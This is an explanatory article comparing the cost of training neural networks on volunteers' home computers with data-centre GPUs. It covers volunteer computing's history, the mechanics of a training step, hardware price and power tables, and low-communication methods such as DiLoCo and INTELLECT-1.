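# Training neural networks on volunteers' computers: the cost compared with data-centre hardware

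## Volunteer computing and how neural networks are trained

Volunteer computing means running a large computation on many privately owned machines whose owners lend them, free or for pay. Astronomers and biologists made it popular around 2000. Since about the start of 2024, a group of start-ups has tried to train neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, in a similar way. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimated in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that these companies had raised around $145 million. Some of them hope to train large models on laptops and gaming PCs that would otherwise sit idle. Whether that can be cheap depends on how much useful arithmetic a borrowed machine does per dollar, and training a neural network demands far more of a group of borrowed machines than searching telescope data does.

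### Independent tasks

A team at the University of California, Berkeley launched SETI@home on 17 May 1999 to look for signs of alien technology in radio telescope recordings. Most such searches use dedicated processing hardware, but the project sent its data over the internet to more than 100,000 volunteered home computers (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, *SETI@home*, 2025).

Dividing the data was simple. According to *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (2011), the team split a 2.5 MHz band of radio frequencies into 256 sub-bands, and each "work unit" held 107 seconds of signal from one sub-band. *Building a scalable global data processing pipeline for large astronomical photometric datasets* (2015) reports that a unit was about 350 kilobytes and needed several hours of processing. Even at one megabit per second, a unit downloads in about three seconds, so the quality of a volunteer's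 connection hardly mattered. Each computer could also work independently, since none needed a result from another.

Folding@home, which began in October 2000, simulates how proteins fold. One processor of the time could simulate about a nanosecond of a protein's motion per day, so simulating a microsecond would have taken it almost three years. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) reports that more than 40,000 participants supplied 10,000 processor-years in roughly twelve months. *Distributed Deep Learning Using Volunteer Computing-Like Paradigm* (Atre, Jha and Rao, 2021) reports that the project reached 2.43 exaFLOP/s (2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in April 2020.

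David Anderson, who directed SETI@home, started work in 2002 on BOINC, software that lets any science project recruit volunteers this way. The volunteer's program periodically collects jobs from the project's server, runs them in the background and uploads the results. If a result misses its deadline, the server gives the job to somebody else, and a project can send the same job to two machines to guard against wrong answers. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, counted about 700,000 active devices. He thought the method was best suited to work where the number of finished jobs matters more than how soon any one of them comes back, and poorly suited to work that moves a lot of data for each unit of computing. *Astropulse* (2012), a paper on another Berkeley radio search, similarly describes BOINC as suitable only for projects whose computing costs more than distributing the data.

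### Where the $125,000 figure comes from

People who argue that volunteer computing is cheap often cite a comparison in which 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁴ operations per second) costs $125,000 on BOINC and $175 million on Amazon's cloud. Atre and colleagues credit it to a 2009 paper by Derrick Kondo and colleagues. BOINC's wiki gives the same two figures, along with $12.4 million for building a cluster, but attributes them only to "one study" of "a typical workload".

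The paper itself, Kondo, Javadi and colleagues' *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Cloud Computing versus Desktop Grids*, contains neither figure. There is no obvious way to get $175 million from its prices, so that figure is best not used. Kondo and colleagues estimated that $12,000 a month would rent about 2 TFLOP/s from Amazon. At that rate, 100 TFLOP/s costs about $7 million a year. With Amazon's small instances, which are much worse value, it costs about $57 million.

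Kondo and colleagues put SETI@home's start-up costs at about $43,000, made up of $25,000 for an air conditioner and $18,000 for six servers, although donors had given the servers. The project then paid about $12,000 a month, of which $10,000 went to two system administrators and programmers. About 318,000 active machines supplied about 515 TFLOP/s. They assumed that the project ran every task three times, which leaves about 172 TFLOP/s of distinct work, about 86 times what the same monthly budget would have rented from Amazon. Staff and servers cost the same whether ten people join or a hundred thousand, so volunteer computing is cheaper only when enough people join. A small project needed about 1,400 volunteer machines before its cost per operation fell below Amazon's, and a project with SETI@home's overheads needed about 4,600.

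This sum leaves out the volunteers' computers, electricity and internet connections. Anderson's later comparison ($100,000 a year for 1 petaFLOP/s, against $42 million on Amazon) omits them too, and he says that volunteers pay for the machines and power while scientists pay for the server and staff. Both estimates show what a scientist saves, not what the computing costs everyone involved. They also apply only to independent, compute-heavy tasks, as Kondo and colleagues state at the start, and training a neural network is a different kind of job.

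### One training step

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training means finding good values for the parameters by repeating one short procedure many times.

The smallest possible network is enough to illustrate the whole procedure. It has a single parameter, w, which multiplies the input. Suppose w starts at 3 and the only training example is an input of 2 with a correct answer of 10.

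1. In the forward pass, the network computes its output: 3 × 2 = 6.
2. The loss measures how wrong that output is. With squared error it is (6 − 10)² = 16.
3. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Here it is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss.
4. The update moves w a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8.

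The next forward pass gives 7.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. A real network does this for all its parameters at once, on a batch of many examples. Its backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, because each layer's gradient depends on the gradient for the layer after it. The backward pass also reuses the activations, the numbers that each layer passed on during the forward pass.

So training has to happen in a certain order. The second layer needs the first layer's activations, the backward pass needs the forward pass, and step two needs the value 3.8 that step one produced. A SETI@home server could hand out its thousandth work unit before anyone had returned the first, but a training run cannot begin its thousandth step until it has finished, or at least approximated, the previous 999.

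Training can be approximated by letting a machine compute its gradient from parameters that are slightly out of date. Engineers call such gradients stale. Atre and colleagues note that staleness tends to slow training and lower the final accuracy, and they saw a small example in their own experiment. They trained an image classifier using the BOINC software, with the training images split into 50 parts and five rented cloud machines standing in for volunteers. After 8.4 hours the classifier was right 73% of the time, while a single machine training in the ordinary way had reached 82%. The gap narrowed as training went on. The model was small and ran on ordinary processors, so the nine-point gap doesn't indicate how much accuracy a large model would lose, but it does show that splitting training across machines on BOINC can lower the accuracy reached in a given time.

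### Dividing the work between machines

Large models need many processors, so engineers divide each training step among them. In data parallelism, every node (one participating machine) holds a copy of the same model, or of the same part of it, and trains on different data. The nodes regularly average their gradients or parameters to keep the copies alike. The method is simple and tolerates failures fairly well, since every surviving node still holds a copy. Its drawback is that each node needs enough memory for the parameters, the activations and the training algorithm's own records. According to *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a company that builds a network for this kind of training and so has a stake in it, GPT-4 needed over 10 terabytes of memory in training. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022, has 80 gigabytes.

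Pipeline parallelism gets round the memory limit by splitting the model into stages of consecutive layers, each on a different node. Activations pass forward through the stages, and gradients pass back. Each node needs memory only for its own layers, but later stages must wait for activations from earlier ones. If any stage has no working node, the whole pipeline stops. Large training runs combine both methods and usually also split individual layers between the processors of one server, which requires the most communication of all.

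Either way, the machines must exchange data, and home connections are far slower than those in a data centre. Gensyn gives the example of a model with 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At two bytes per parameter, each node has to share 2 gigabytes at every step. That takes at least 16 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second. In a typical cluster of H100s, each GPU has a network port of 400 gigabits per second, which moves the same data in about 0.04 seconds. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download, and at an upload speed of 20 megabits per second the transfer takes over 13 minutes, 20,000 times as long as in the cluster.

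Processors in a data centre exchange updates several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. A home machine exchanging updates that often would spend nearly all its time waiting. More bandwidth would not eliminate the delay. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a message between machines 6,000 kilometres apart takes at least 30 milliseconds each way.

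### The cost of a useful operation

All of these losses fit into one equation:

cost per useful operation = hourly cost / (3600 × F × u × s × v)

F is the spec-sheet speed, the highest rate the maker states for the chip, in operations per second. Multiplying F by 3,600 gives the operations the chip could do in an hour. The other three terms are fractions that reduce this number. Utilisation, u, is the share of the spec-sheet speed that a run uses for training arithmetic, and it falls whenever a processor waits for data. It can be low even in data centres. Gensyn puts Meta's utilisation in training Llama 3.1 at 38 to 43%. Learning efficiency, s, is the compute that ordinary training needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute that the method at hand needs. It falls when arithmetic teaches the model less than it should, for example because gradients are stale. The last term, v, is the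 share of the work that is not spent checking other machines' results. If two volunteers each do every task, v is one half.

Take two invented machines with round numbers, a rented data-centre GPU and a gaming card at home.

| | Data-centre GPU | Home card |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| F | 10¹⁵ per second | 10¹⁴ per second |
| u | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| s | 1 | 0.8 |
| v | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of 10¹⁸ operations at spec-sheet speed | $0.56 | $0.28 |
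| Cost of 10¹⁸ useful operations | $1.39 | $2.78 |

Computing on the home card costs half as much as on the data-centre GPU at spec-sheet speed, but twice as much once the three fractions are included. None of the fractions is absurd on its own, but multiplied together (0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5) they leave a tenth of the card's spec-sheet speed. With every other number unchanged, the home card would match the data-centre GPU on cost if u × s × v rose from 0.1 to 0.2.

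The hourly cost depends on who is paying. An operator, meaning the organisation that starts and coordinates a run, may pay a contributor nothing, and the equation then gives zero whatever the fractions are. The SETI@home comparison treated its volunteers roughly this way. The contributor still bears a marginal cost, mainly electricity and wear, for using a machine already bought. The full cost adds a share of the purchase price and of housing the machine. An operator that wants strangers to stay for months has to consider at least their marginal cost, even if it never appears in the operator's accounts.

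### Why the answer matters

The obvious reason to train on volunteers' computers is money. Gensyn argues that training the most capable models now costs too much for nearly everyone, and that pooled hardware could let outsiders back in. Kryś and colleagues agree that this might spread power more widely, but expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any useful technique that a volunteer network develops.

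Using volunteers' computers could also reduce the need to supply so much electricity in one place. The publication Transformer cites forecasts that by 2030 the largest training runs will need data centres drawing five gigawatts, about as much as New York City, and the US has trouble making that much power available at a single site. Volunteers' computers use electricity connections that already exist. However, companies can also spread the load by linking several of their own data centres with fibre. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible.

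Regulation may depend most directly on the cost. Several existing or proposed legal frameworks single out models by the number of operations used to train them, and governments have relied on large runs happening at large, visible sites. Kryś and colleagues worry that developers could split a run into pieces to stay under a threshold, and that a network with no central coordinator would leave regulators with nobody to inspect and no way to shut it down. The compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears were overstated, because only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even across several locations, and that is few enough for a government to watch. Their argument is good for linked data centres, but it would be much weaker if millions of privately owned machines could do the same training at a price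 somebody was willing to pay.

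## The price of raw computation on home and data-centre hardware

The price of raw computation depends on two terms in the cost equation that don't involve networks, the hourly cost of a machine and its spec-sheet speed, F. It is what arithmetic would cost if the machine never waited for data or repeated work and its results never needed checking. This price depends heavily on whose costs are counted. The electricity for an otherwise idle gaming card costs about a fifth as much as renting the same speed in a data centre. But a company that buys the newest data-centre chips pays about as much per operation, hardware included, as the gaming card's owner pays for electricity alone.

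### What an hour costs

The hourly cost of any machine has a purchase part and an electricity part:

hourly cost = P / L + (W / 1000) × k × e

P is the purchase price, L is the number of hours the machine will run before it fails or becomes obsolete, W is the chip's rated power in watts, and e is the price of a kilowatt-hour. The factor k accounts for power used beyond the chip itself, such as by the rest of the computer, losses in the power supply, and cooling.

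Training on a machine someone already owns has a marginal cost close to that of the electricity alone, unless training wears the machine out. At worst, each hour of training uses up an hour of the machine's life, and the marginal cost equals the full cost, including the hardware. The true figure lies between the two.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the total power draw of an AI data centre at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which makes k about 2. For a gaming PC, 1.25 is a reasonable assumption, though air conditioning in a hot summer would raise it. American households pay roughly 18 cents per kilowatt-hour and industrial customers about half that, so the calculations below use 18 cents for homes and 9 cents for data centres. AI chips typically last three to six years, according to Epoch AI. Running day and night for five years comes to 43,800 hours.

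Nvidia's RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card of its generation, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. Assuming the rest of the PC costs $700, the whole machine costs $2,699.

1. The purchase part is $2,699 / 43,800 = $0.06 an hour.
2. The electricity part is 0.575 × 1.25 × $0.18 = $0.13 an hour.
3. The marginal cost is therefore about $0.13 an hour and the full cost about $0.19.
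4. At 209.5 TFLOP/s, the card needs 1.33 hours for 10¹⁸ operations, which cost $0.17 at marginal cost and $0.25 at full cost.

Electricity makes up two-thirds of the full cost. On a data-centre chip the proportions are the other way round.

### Which speed to count

A gaming card has several advertised speeds, and using the wrong one can badly distort the comparison. Nvidia lists the RTX 4090, the 5090's predecessor, at 82.6 TFLOP/s for its shader cores, the general-purpose units that draw graphics. Its matrix units, which only multiply and add blocks of numbers, reach 165.2 TFLOP/s in BF16 when they keep running sums in 32-bit numbers. In another 16-bit format, they reach 330.3 TFLOP/s if the sums are also 16-bit, and 660.6 if the chip can also skip zeros.

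Training is almost entirely matrix multiplication. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) found that it made up more than 99% of the operations in three Llama models. Matrix speed is therefore the right basis for comparing training hardware, and comparing a 4090's shader speed with an H100's matrix speed makes the 4090 look half as fast as it is. The fair comparison uses matrix speed in dense BF16 (no skipped zeros) with 32-bit sums, which is 165.2 TFLOP/s for the 4090 and 989.5 for the H100.

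This convention puts gaming cards at a slight disadvantage. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a small language model on 5090s, describes the card's matrix units as artificially limited to half their real peak when the sums are 32-bit. The team did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which doubles the spec-sheet speed of both the 5090 and the H200 (the H100's successor, with more memory), so the ratio between them doesn't change.

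### Six machines

Nvidia's Blackwell generation is the natural choice to represent data-centre chips in late 2026. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that in December 2025 the installed chips of the previous generation, which includes the H100, had just over half the total computing power of the installed Blackwell chips. Nvidia has begun shipping Blackwell's successor, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no Rubin revenue up to July 2026. Google's chips are the nearest rival, with about 800,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

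The comparison uses the B200, the original Blackwell chip. AI Chip Wars (2026), a hobbyist tracking site, lists it at 2,250 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The updated version, the B300, outsold it by late 2025. Epoch AI puts the B300's price 10 to 20% higher, mainly because it has about 100 gigabytes more memory.

A data centre pays more for a GPU than the price of the chip, because the GPU needs a server around it. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $25,600 in 2025, or about $35,000 with its share of a server. For Blackwell, Nvidia's chief executive gave a range of $30,000 to $40,000 for the chip, and one analyst firm's estimate for full racks works out at $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. *DumpsterCluster*, discussed below, uses a much higher figure of $75,000. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) gives the H100's rated power as 700 watts.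 CodeSOTA's *RTX 4090* (2026) lists a price of $1,599 for the 4090.

Spec sheets for desktop processors don't list a comparable speed, but it can be calculated from the design. A processor with eight cores at 4.5 GHz, each with two vector units that multiply and add eight 32-bit numbers per cycle, runs at 8 × 4.5 × 10⁹ × 2 × 8 × 2, or about 1.15 TFLOP/s. It is assumed to draw 120 watts and cost $300.

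Xue and colleagues give a figure of up to 27 TFLOP/s for laptops like those with Apple's M3 Pro chip. They don't specify the number format, and the chip's graphics cores alone reach only about a quarter of that in 32-bit arithmetic, so 27 is best treated as an upper limit. The calculations use a power draw of 50 watts for the whole laptop and a price of $2,000.

| | Desktop CPU | Laptop | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
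|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spec-sheet speed (TFLOP/s) | 1.15 (32-bit) | up to 27 | 165.2 | 209.5 | 989.5 | 2,250 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | about 10 usable | 24 | 32 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 90 | 150 | 1,008 | 1,792 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Rated power (W) | 120 | 50 | 450 | 575 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Price of chip or card | $300 | n/a | $1,599 | $1,999 | $25,600 | $35,000 |
| Price with the computer around it | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,299 | $2,699 | $35,000 | $46,500 |
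| Operations per joule (× 10¹²) | 0.01 | up to 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.41 | 2.25 |
| Electricity for 10¹⁸ operations | $6.51 | $0.09 | $0.17 | $0.17 | $0.04 | $0.02 |
| Full cost of 10¹⁸ operations | $12 | $0.56 | $0.26 | $0.25 | $0.26 | $0.15 |

Gaming cards have by far the lowest purchase price for their speed. A 4090 or 5090 costs under $10 per TFLOP/s, a B200 about $16 and an H100 about $26. But the B200 does about six times as many operations per joule as either gaming card, and the electricity this saves over five years of continuous use more than covers its higher price. The full costs of the 4090, the 5090 and the H100 are so close that small changes in the assumptions would change their order. The data-centre figures exclude the building and staff, and the home figures assume that the PC runs continuously.

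Gaming cards have good memory bandwidth for their computing speed. A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers it has fetched from memory, and a 5090 can fetch one byte for every 117 operations it can perform, compared with one for every 295 on an H100. So within a single machine, there is no obvious reason for a gaming card to fall further short of its spec-sheet speed than an H100 does.

### An idle card or a rented one

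Luo and colleagues collected prices from a public rental platform on 16 August 2026. Renting an H200 cost $4.00 an hour, and renting an A100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of 2020, cost $1.79. They use $3.25 an hour for the H100.

An RTX 4090 is a sixth as fast as an H100, and renting a sixth of an H100 costs $0.54 an hour. A 4090 running at home draws about 0.56 kilowatts, which costs $0.10 an hour, less than a fifth of the rent. Electricity would have to cost about 96 cents per kilowatt-hour to match the rent, and even German households, who pay some of the highest prices in the world, pay around 40.

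The group could also rent gaming cards. CodeSOTA lists the April 2026 price of a 4090 as $0.29 an hour on a "spot" basis, meaning the provider can take the machine back at short notice. The owner's electricity still costs only about a third of that, and would match the rental price at a tariff of 52 cents per kilowatt-hour.

This margin limits how much speed a volunteer network can lose and still be cheaper. In the earlier invented example, a home card that kept a tenth of its spec-sheet speed cost more for the same work than a data-centre GPU that kept 40%. At the real prices for a 4090 and a rented H100, the home card needs to keep only about 7.5% to break even, so it would be cheaper at a tenth, provided its owner wants nothing beyond the electricity bill.

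Peck, in *Study finds consumer GPUs can cut AI inference costs*, reports a comparison from io.net, which sells access to a decentralised network of GPUs. Four 4090s delivered 62 to 78% of an H100's throughput at about half the cost. io.net has an obvious interest in that result, and it tested running finished models, which needs much less communication than training them. Still, the numbers are believable as a measure of raw speed. Four 4090s have 67% of an H100's spec-sheet speed, which is within io.net's range, and at the rents above they would cost 36% as much, or 53% as much per unit of speed. The H100 was more energy-efficient in the study, as expected from the spec sheets.

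### Processors and laptops lent for nothing

Most home computers have no powerful gaming card. The electricity to run an ordinary desktop processor costs more than renting a GPU to do the same work. The eight-core chip in the table uses about $0.65 of electricity a day to do arithmetic that an H100 could do for $0.09 of rental time, so its owner would spend less by donating the rental fee instead.

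Better processors narrow the gap but don't close it. A 16-core desktop chip with wider vector units and BF16 instructions could reach about 9 TFLOP/s at perhaps 200 watts. At the household electricity price, its power alone would cost about $1.36 per 10¹⁸ operations, compared with $0.91 for a rented H100.

At a claimed 27 TFLOP/s and 50 watts, a laptop uses about $0.009 of electricity an hour, while renting the same speed as a slice of an H100 would cost $0.089. Even at a quarter of the claimed speed, the electricity would cost less than half the rent. Buying laptops for this purpose makes little sense, since their full cost is more than double that of a gaming PC, but running idle ones costs less than renting the same computation.

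Each laptop contributes little computation. Xue and colleagues put the average idle time of personal devices at eight hours a day. In that time, a laptop does at most $0.71 worth of H100 arithmetic and uses $0.07 of electricity. A fixed cost for each machine, such as a download, a support request or a minute of someone's attention, could easily use up the remaining $0.64. Matching an H100 would take about 37 laptops running at maximum throughput, and matching a B200 would take 83. Six 4090s match an H100, as would about 860 of the desktop processors.

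### Owning the data-centre chips

Renting an H100 for $3.25 an hour costs three and a half times as much as buying and powering one, which comes to $0.93 an hour. That includes about $0.80 for the H100 and its share of a server, spread over five years, and $0.13 for electricity. If the server lasted only three years, the total would be $1.46, still less than half the rent. The rest of the rent pays for the building, network, staff, hours without a customer, and the provider's profit.

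A large AI company that buys its own chips faces a very different comparison from a university group. Its B200s cost about $0.15 per 10¹⁸ operations, against $0.17 for a gaming card's electricity. A three-year life would raise the B200 figure to $0.24, and a share of the building would add a little more, so the two are roughly level. That leaves no margin to cover what is lost over a home internet connection. At the $0.15 figure, home cards would have to turn about 45% of their spec-sheet speed into useful arithmetic to match B200s that reach 40%.

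Once the company has bought the chips, the comparison is even less favourable to volunteers. Electricity for 10¹⁸ operations costs the company $0.02 on a B200 and $0.04 on an H100. Electricity for the same work would cost at least four times as much on borrowed gaming cards as on the idle H100s.

The gaming cards' full cost also rises if they work only part of the day. A 5090 PC bought for training and run eight hours a night works 14,600 hours in five years, and its full cost rises from $0.25 to $0.42 per 10¹⁸ operations. In practice the owner bought the PC for games, so how much of the purchase price to count towards training is a matter of judgement. Counting none of it is reasonable if the card would otherwise sit idle, but not if the network expects people to buy cards to join.

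Luo and colleagues reach a more favourable figure for gaming cards, calculating that a 5090 does about 2.7 times as much computation per dollar as an H200. Their 5090 cost, $0.31 an hour, spreads the price and electricity of their own servers over five years, while their H200 cost is a public rental price that includes the provider's margin. Some private providers quoted them similar rents for 5090s, so the ratio is right for somebody who can rent at that price. It doesn't show that 5090s are the better purchase, because the same five-year calculation puts an H200 with its share of a server at about $1.02 an hour, or $0.29 per 10¹⁸ operations, against $0.41 for their 5090s. They also chose gaming cards because export restrictions and cost put Blackwell data-centre chips out of their reach.

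Nearly all the cost of very old data-centre hardware is electricity, as with an idle gaming card. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) studied second-hand V100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of 2017, bought for $60 each. A group of 128 cost $7,680, about a tenth of the assumed $75,000 price of one B200, and ran an 8-billion-parameter model 3.6 times as fast. The assumed price is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for the chip, so the real saving on hardware is smaller. The study also found that newer GPUs were clearly cheaper to run, and that the V100s didn't always have the lowest overall cost on a larger model. By the formula above, a V100 uses about $0.12 of electricity per 10¹⁸ operations at the industrial tariff, five times as much as a B200.

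### Why data centres do not buy gaming cards

A 5090 costs under $10 per TFLOP/s and a B200 costs $16, but one reason for data-centre companies to buy B200s is that they need less power for the same computing speed. A site with 100 megawatts could power about 50,000 B200s, with a combined spec-sheet speed of 112 exaFLOP/s, or about 87,000 5090s, with a combined 18 exaFLOP/s. A company that is short of power, as many now are, would get about a sixth of the computing from the cheaper cards.

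Memory is a second obstacle. Gaming cards have more memory per unit of speed than an H100, but each card has only 24 or 32 gigabytes, so a large model must be split into more pieces. This increases the traffic between chips, where gaming cards are weakest. An H200 exchanges data with the other GPUs in its server at 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection. The 5090 has no NVLink and must use the ordinary slots on the motherboard, which carry at most about 128 gigabytes per second.

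Nvidia's driver also prevents gaming cards from using those slots to send data directly to one another, so every transfer between cards goes through the server's main memory. Luo and colleagues modified the driver to allow direct transfers, which raised one-way transfer speed from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes per second and the speed of averaging data across all eight cards in a server from about 15 to 27 gigabytes per second. A second modification, which let the cards communicate more directly with other servers, roughly doubled the speed of averaging across three servers.

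With these changes and a 400-gigabit network between servers, their 5090s did useful arithmetic at a median of 238 TFLOP/s per card when training on 24 cards. That is 73% of a theoretical peak weighted for their mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. On 96 cards the rate fell to 192 TFLOP/s per card, or about 59%. These results show that gaming cards can train a model efficiently in proper servers with a fast network. Cards in people's homes would have the same chips but not the fast network. The model also had only 2 billion parameters, and they warn that the card's memory could become a bottleneck for larger ones.

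Reliability is a weaker argument against gaming cards than it used to be. A flipped bit in memory can corrupt a gradient, and averaging then spreads the error to every copy of the model, so data-centre GPUs have memory that corrects errors. According to Nvidia, the memory type in the 5090 also corrects single-bit errors, and this protection is always on. The 4090's older memory lacks that built-in correction, but it detects faulty transfers and repeats them.

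The last obstacle is legal. Nvidia's licence for its gaming driver does not allow data-centre use, except for blockchain processing. Luo and colleagues blame the licence for the lack of a widely available public market in rented 5090s, and because of it they withheld details of one of their driver modifications. Some platforms rent out 4090s anyway. The clause restricts companies more than volunteers, since a PC in somebody's bedroom is not in a data centre on any ordinary reading. It also lets Nvidia charge data-centre customers more per unit of speed, which helps explain why idle gaming cards look so cheap next to a rented H100.

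### 100,000 desktops against a $250 million cluster

Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) proposed Learning@home, a system for training on home computers, in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*. They wrote that the raw computing power of 100,000 desktops at $2,500 each "dwarfs that of a $250M server pod", referring to the cluster that trained GPT-3. The desktops would also cost $250 million in total, so this amounts to a claim that they give much more computing power for the same money.

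How 100,000 volunteers' desktops compared with Microsoft's cluster in 2020 depends on which measure of speed is used. Ryabinin and Gusev assumed that a typical volunteer's graphics card ran at 4 to 14 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 cards would total 0.4 to 1.4 exaFLOP/s. Microsoft said that year that its cluster had 10,000 GPUs. If all were V100s, which run at 15.7 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, the cluster totalled about 0.16 exaFLOP/s, and the desktops were 2.5 to 9 times as fast.

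But the V100 also has matrix units, which reach 125 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.25 exaFLOP/s for the cluster. Many home cards in 2020 had no matrix units and gained little from 16-bit numbers, so a typical mix of volunteers' PCs would at best have matched the cluster. A fleet of 100,000 newer gaming cards, at around 80 TFLOP/s each, would have reached 8 exaFLOP/s. So the claim holds for 100,000 well-equipped gaming PCs, but not for the typical PCs that Ryabinin and Gusev described.

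The same budget in 2026 gives a closer result. If every $2,500 desktop contains a 4090 bought at list price, the fleet has 16.5 exaFLOP/s. Spending $250 million on Blackwell racks at $46,500 per GPU buys about 5,400 chips with a total of 12 exaFLOP/s. The desktops are ahead by only a little over a third, and they draw about 56 megawatts, compared with 11 for the Blackwell chips. Running day and night, the desktops would use about $89 million of electricity a year and the Blackwell chips about $8.5 million. Within three years, the desktops' owners would have paid more for electricity than for the computers.

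## Keeping copies of a model in step over home internet connections

Nodes that train copies of the same model must repeatedly average them, and waiting for each exchange over a home connection sharply lowers utilisation, u. Several methods reduce the data exchanged, but most of them lower learning efficiency, s, and lower it further as the number of copies grows.

### Averaging after every step

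The time for one exchange is easy to estimate:

time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter / bandwidth

The factor of two is there because the nodes first have to add up everyone's changes and then pass the total back to everyone. (The earlier example of a model with 1 billion parameters counted only one of these transfers.)

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second, or 36 gigabits in ten minutes. Half of that, 18 gigabits, is enough for a model with about 560 million parameters at 32 bits each, which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million. A model of that size, tiny by current standards, would therefore need a ten-minute exchange after every training step.

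DeepSeek-V3, a language model released by a Chinese company in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in roughly 235,000 steps of about 63 million tokens each. At 60 megabits per second, the exchange between copies at each step would take 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second, or a little over eight days. The exchanges for the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

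Nodes can spend less time waiting on slow home connections by averaging their copies of the model less often, rounding the numbers they send, sending only some of them, or continuing to compute during transfers. Recent runs combine several of these methods.

### Many steps between averages

Most later work starts from *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a method from Google DeepMind. Each node trains alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges with the others.

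1. Every node starts from the same parameters.
2. Each node trains on its own data for a fixed number of local steps, using an ordinary training algorithm. The usual choice is AdamW, which scales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients.
3. Each node works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The nodes average these changes.
5. An "outer" update moves the shared parameters by the average change, plus a share of the movement from earlier rounds (momentum). Every node then continues from the result.

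Suppose a parameter starts the round at 3.0, and two nodes finish with 3.4 and 3.2. The average change is 0.3, so without momentum both nodes would start the next round at 3.3.

With 500 local steps, the nodes exchange data 500 times less often than if they did so after every step. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight nodes and a model of 150 million parameters. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better), compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same compute. A single copy that used the same compute for eight times as many updates did better than both, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

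With 64 nodes the perplexity was 14.96, hardly better than with eight, although the larger group did eight times as much computing.

It isn't clear how long the gap between averages can safely be. Douillard and colleagues found that lengthening it from 50 local steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that larger models tolerate long gaps better than small ones. In the *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) experiments, however, 1,000 local steps made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but clearly harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The large runs described below used 30 to 100 steps.

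### INTELLECT-1 and rounded numbers

Rounding the numbers that nodes send reduces traffic without changing how often they communicate. The start-up Prime Intellect used rounding to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, in late 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how each node replaced its 32-bit changes to the model with 8-bit codes. The codes cover 256 levels, spread over six standard deviations on either side of the mean. Nodes rounded the numbers only for sending and added them in 32 bits, which keeps rounding errors from building up. Rounding cut the traffic to a quarter, and communicating only once every 100 local steps cut it by another factor of 100, so the nodes sent 400 times less data than in ordinary data parallelism.

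Thirty companies and individuals contributed to this run, providing data-centre servers with eight H100s each rather than home computers. Up to 14 servers took part at a time, in as many as eight data centres on three continents. The run took 42 days and covered 1 trillion tokens.

A hundred local steps took about 38 minutes, and the GPUs then waited while the nodes completed an exchange. The median exchange between nodes all over the world took 469 seconds, so the GPUs waited 17% of the time. Between nodes within the United States it took 103 seconds, and they waited 4% of the time. Jaghouar and colleagues also give an average of about 10 minutes for worldwide exchanges, because some took far longer than the median. With that average, the GPUs waited 21% of the time. The GPUs ran at 43.3% of their spec-sheet speed with no communication, 41.4% within the United States and 36.0% worldwide.

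Exchanging 10 billion 8-bit numbers in 469 seconds takes about 340 megabits per second. By the formula above, if the same run had used home connections at 60 megabits per second, the exchange would have taken 44 minutes, longer than the computing, and the servers would have been idle more than half the time.

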